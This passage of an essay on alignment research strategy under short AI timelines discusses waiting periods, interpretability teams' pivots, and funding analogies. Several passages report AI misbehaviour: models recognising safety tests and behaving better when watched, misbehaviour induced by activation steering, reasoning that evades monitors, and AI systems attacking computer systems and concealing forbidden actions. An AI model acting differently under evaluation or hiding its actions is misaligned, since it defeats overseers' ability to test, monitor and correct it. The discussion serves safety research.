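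Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and the 14-day wait by about four weeks if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use. Under a one-year median, a 126-day delay would raise the long shot's chance of success from 7.2% to 9.1%, still too low to beat the quick project.

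A much longer delay would change which project to choose. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed postponing superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power more widely. If that happened, the five-stage long shot would almost certainly finish in time. A researcher with a one-year median should choose it over a single quick project if the chance of such a delay is above about 16%. Few people would put the chance that high without an international agreement. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

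Research can also change the date, and if it does, Mintz-Woo's other condition for using a hazard rate as a discount rate fails too. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Alignment work that meets the company's standard would then let training start sooner, and work that exposes a serious fault could postpone it.

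Delaying AI helps every project that needs the time. With a one-year median, an extra year roughly doubles the chance that a long project will finish before AI arrives. Spending a few months demonstrating a danger, with a 5% chance of gaining that year, would therefore raise the expected value of every such project by about 5%. If twenty equally valuable projects are under way, the demonstration is worth about as much as one more such project.

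## How research groups respond to shorter and longer horizons

Within about a year of each other, two well-known interpretability teams announced that they had changed direction. Both had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, explaining everything a model does from the numbers inside it. This might let people check directly whether a model is deceiving them, but it is a long shot because nobody knows whether it is possible or how long it would take. Both teams moved towards work that could be useful sooner, which fits the general case for favouring known approaches when timelines are short.

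A team can also make this move for other reasons. In the bandit example, a researcher with a three-year median forecast quits when the belief in the risky idea falls to 14%. Suppose the belief is 20%. The researcher should quit if the median shortens to one year, which raises the cut-off to 23%, if known work becomes 50% more valuable, which raises the cut-off to 24%, or if another year of failure pushes the belief below 14%. All three decisions look the same from outside, but a longer forecast is a reason to return only for someone who quit because time was short.

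### From reverse-engineering to testable tasks

Neel Nanda's team announced its change of approach on 1 December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now starts from a problem that it thinks people must solve for AGI to go well, then looks for a "proxy task", a test on today's models that shows whether the research is making progress. For example, if the problem is that future models may behave differently when they notice they are being tested, the proxy task might be to stop a current model from doing so.

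The team cut back most on sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of its work in 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, where each item ideally corresponds to a concept people can recognise. The team still studies models' internals and uses autoencoders to find things nobody thought to look for. It also kept time-limited, curiosity-driven projects and would develop new methods where simple ones fail.

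*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives evidence from past work as the main reason for the pivot. The team was "disappointed by the amount of progress made by ambitious mech interp work", both its own and other people's. In early 2024 it had measured progress by how accurately autoencoders reproduced a model's activity. Nanda says he learned little from this. Nobody knew how small the error had to be before the method became useful, so a better score didn't show whether the approach would work.

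The team learned much more from practical tests. It had predicted that detectors built from autoencoders would handle unfamiliar data better than simpler detectors, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They did well at discovery, for instance by revealing that models represent internally which people and places they can recall facts about.

The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misbehaviour on existing alignment tests, partly because it was good at recognising them. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activity as it worked. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Autoencoders, despite years of investment in them, did no better than this very simple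 method.

Timelines matter less in the Google DeepMind team's account. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. But it says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were twenty years away, because research with regular tests makes faster progress for the same effort. A longer forecast would therefore make the work somewhat less urgent, but it would not lead the team to resume its old programme.

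The order of events supports this. MATS's mentor profile, *Neel Nanda*, dates Nanda's growing pessimism about the ambitious programme to mid-2024, well over a year before the announcement. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised his view that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and attributed this to technical and practical barriers. Timelines weren't especially short around the end of 2025 either, when Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers was still about four years away.

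The alternatives to autoencoder research had also improved. Before 2025, researchers had seen hardly any models change their behaviour because they suspected they were being tested, so nobody could study this properly. By the end of 2025, this behaviour was spoiling real safety tests. In the bandit model, better alternatives raise the value of the safe option, which would have been a reason to switch even if autoencoders had done somewhat better.

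### How long a trial should last

For exploratory projects, the team aims to get a good signal within two weeks and to drop a direction that shows no promise by then. A researcher who wants to continue without a proxy task may extend the trial, but only once. Whether this limit is sensible depends on how quickly good directions show promise. Suppose a direction has a 40% chance of being good, and 80% of good directions give a signal within two weeks. If no signal appears in that time, the chance that the direction is good falls to 12%, which is a strong reason to stop. If only 30% of good directions give a signal that soon, the chance falls only to 32%, and a researcher who always stopped at two weeks without a signal would discard 70% of the good directions.

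Google DeepMind accepts that some research, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer trials. It thinks many researchers persist too long with unproductive work, and describes the time limit as a point to decide consciously whether to continue.

Google DeepMind also describes a success that a strict limit might have prevented. A project led by Christina Lu, under Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers explored for a month or two before they found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to this character. This gave them their first testable questions, such as whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to manipulate. If they had insisted on a proxy task from the start, the project might have failed. Google DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's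 team partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, which make interesting discoveries easier. It doesn't expect most researchers to have both.

### A horizon of 18 months

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change a year later. It had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Amodei had earlier hoped that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

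*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now puts more of its effort into research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team focuses on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic science on how models think and generalise from training, but this work is less closely tied to breaking the network down completely into its parts.

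Lindsey's first reasons concern the demand for interpretability. One is that it "is needed for present-day safety work." Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that inspects internal activity doesn't rely on what the model writes. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out what led them to do it.

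Evidence about the old approach also mattered. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to achieve, while translating internal activity into ordinary text is going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although they aren't reliable enough to be its main defence.

The chosen horizon closely matches the shortest forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, though none of these reasons is itself a forecast. The next table shows how much of its value a result keeps under the two hazard rates implied by the AI Futures Project's November estimates and under Toby Ord's much broader forecast.

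| Result ready after | Hazard rate of 38% a year | Hazard rate of 92% a year | Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 83% | 63% | 98% |
| 18 months | 57% | 25% | 95% |
| 5 years | 15% | 1% | 80% |
| 10 years | 2% | Less than 0.1% | Just under 60% |

A ten-year horizon like the one Nanda's team named in 2025 is far too long under the short forecasts. Anthropic's 18-month limit seems needlessly strict under Ord's forecast, since a five-year project still keeps most of its value. Someone who shares Ord's forecast could still agree with Anthropic about monitoring, because the deadline for a new monitor is when models' written reasoning stops being useful, which may be years before transformative AI. This argument doesn't apply to a theory meant for much more capable systems, so a theorist has no reason to adopt the 18-month limit merely because Anthropic did.

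### Disagreement about the change

In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, a critic named Richard argued that asking for a payoff within a fixed time steers people away from important science. He said Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years. He wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that would let people know in advance that a method will work.

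Rohin Shah, who had influenced the team's new approach, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from what Richard calls engineering. He thinks monitoring and AI control could make the difference between catastrophe and survival, even if nobody can be sure beforehand that they will be enough. Their disagreement is mostly about whether known approaches can succeed, and only slightly about how much time is left. It is also hard to settle the question from history, because people remember Newton but forget the curious researchers who found nothing.

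Google DeepMind concedes to Richard that undirected research may well produce the most important insights and that some of the field should continue with it, though its own members disagree about how much. But it believes that researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher choosing a project should probably pick something more practical. Because this claim is about the balance of the whole field, it gives someone with an unusually promising theory much less reason to quit than it gives others.

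Other critics dispute the evidence. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which appeared four days after the Google DeepMind post, argues that reports of the programme's death "have been greatly exaggerated", citing progress in finding simpler circuits (the small parts of a network that carry out particular tasks) that still describe faithfully what the network does. It also argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really happening. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that a team may improve its score on a task without understanding the model, though it grants that it is hard to persuade people to back slow bets when timelines are short.

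The outlook for the ambitious programme has also changed since Nanda's team left it. Researchers had turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, calls his view a working hypothesis.

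*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether single neurons are useful for safety work in language models. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than detectors trained on labelled examples. Using them to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

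If Cammarata is right, the disappointing results are stronger evidence against autoencoders than against the goal of understanding networks. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an outsider's account of those results, in which different teams mapped the same model and got different answers. That disagreement is strong evidence against the maps, but a better method might still reach the goal. Nanda's team had further reasons for doubt. Networks compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret, and today's agents work through long chains of steps that no map of a single step can explain.

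New results like these can justify a return only if they outweigh the other reasons for leaving. A researcher who left with a 10% belief that the ambitious programme can work, and then sees evidence four times as likely if it can than if it can't, should now hold a 31% belief. In the bandit example with a median timeline of one year, the cut-off is 23%, so the researcher should return. But if known work has also become 50% more valuable, the cut-off is 37% and the researcher should stay away.

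Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* predicts that the science will advance quickly enough to matter, and Cammarata describes AI agents running experiments on a large scale. In the bandit model, faster progress means a higher λ, the rate at which a good idea succeeds. If agents triple λ, a one-year median timeline gives the same cut-off as a three-year median did before. Optimists and pessimists about interpretability can therefore agree on timelines but disagree about whether there is enough time for the research to succeed.

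### Scientists whose funders tolerate failure

The two announcements can't show what either team would have done with a longer horizon, so it helps to compare similar researchers who worked under different terms. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two groups of American life scientists. The first group was 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s. The institute funds people instead of projects, for five years at a time, and tolerates early failure. The second group was 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health, which last three to five years, pay for a specified project and are hard to renew without results.

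The economists weighted the prize-winners to resemble the Howard Hughes investigators before appointment, then compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more flops, papers cited less than anything they had written before, which the economists take as a sign of riskier work. The investigators' move into newer topics seems better evidence of exploration, because flops rose about as much as total output.

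This supports the idea that good scientists explore more when they won't lose their laboratory over a failed attempt. It is weaker evidence about the effect of funding length, because the longest government grants also last five years. Much of the difference probably comes from how each funder treats failure. The institute also funds people generously and selects those it expects to do well, and weighting can only partly correct for that selection.

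Another, more basic difference from alignment is that a discovery in biology is about as useful in ten years as in three, so a short grant makes a biologist act as if time were short when it isn't. An alignment researcher whose median forecast is one year really is short of time, and no funder can change that. But a funder can remove the added pressure to show results before the next renewal, for example by guaranteeing a year's salary. The researcher might still choose quick work, but because of the forecast rather than the fear of losing a job.

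### Engineers and start-ups that change course

A decision to quit may reveal little about whether an idea is good. Ganglmair and colleagues studied proposals by internet engineers, and their model's estimates imply that about 60% were good enough to publish and that authors abandoned two-thirds of those. Of every 100 proposals, authors dropped about 40 good ones and 40 bad ones.

Faster learning would have saved many of these ideas. With a 17% chance of a breakthrough per revision, two-thirds of good ideas would be lost if everyone gave up after about two revisions. If the chance were 34% and authors were just as patient, they would lose about 41%. Ganglmair and colleagues found that authors learned faster when they were experienced or when their proposals attracted more attention from the community. An alignment team that has no more time to spend on an idea may still be able to get better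 criticism sooner, and proxy tasks have a similar purpose.

The study also simulated subsidies for research and prizes for publication. Subsidies increased output more, but prizes did better once the economists counted the value of what researchers would otherwise have done. The study doesn't measure the effect of a deadline, because the engineers could return to an idea years later and still publish it. Their committees could also recognise a good standard more reliably than anyone can recognise a solution to alignment.

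Kirtley and O'Mahony (2020), in *What is a pivot?*, followed seven young energy and clean-technology companies. The companies changed strategy only when new information contradicted what their leaders believed or widened their view of what was possible. Most changes were small, adding or dropping one part of the strategy, and a complete change of direction emerged only after many of them. Both interpretability teams fit this pattern, since each announced a shift that had already been under way for about a year. A team therefore publishes a change of direction some time after the beliefs behind it have changed.

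Seven companies can show how such decisions happen, but not how much a shorter horizon changes them. Each start-up also has its own deadline, which comes when its money runs out. Suppose ten start-ups each have a median of three years left, at a constant hazard, and fail independently. The chance that at least one lasts more than five years and can finish a slow project is 98%. If ten alignment teams instead face the same uncertain arrival date for transformative AI, with the same median, the chance that any of them gets more than five years is only 31%, because its arrival would cut off all ten at once.
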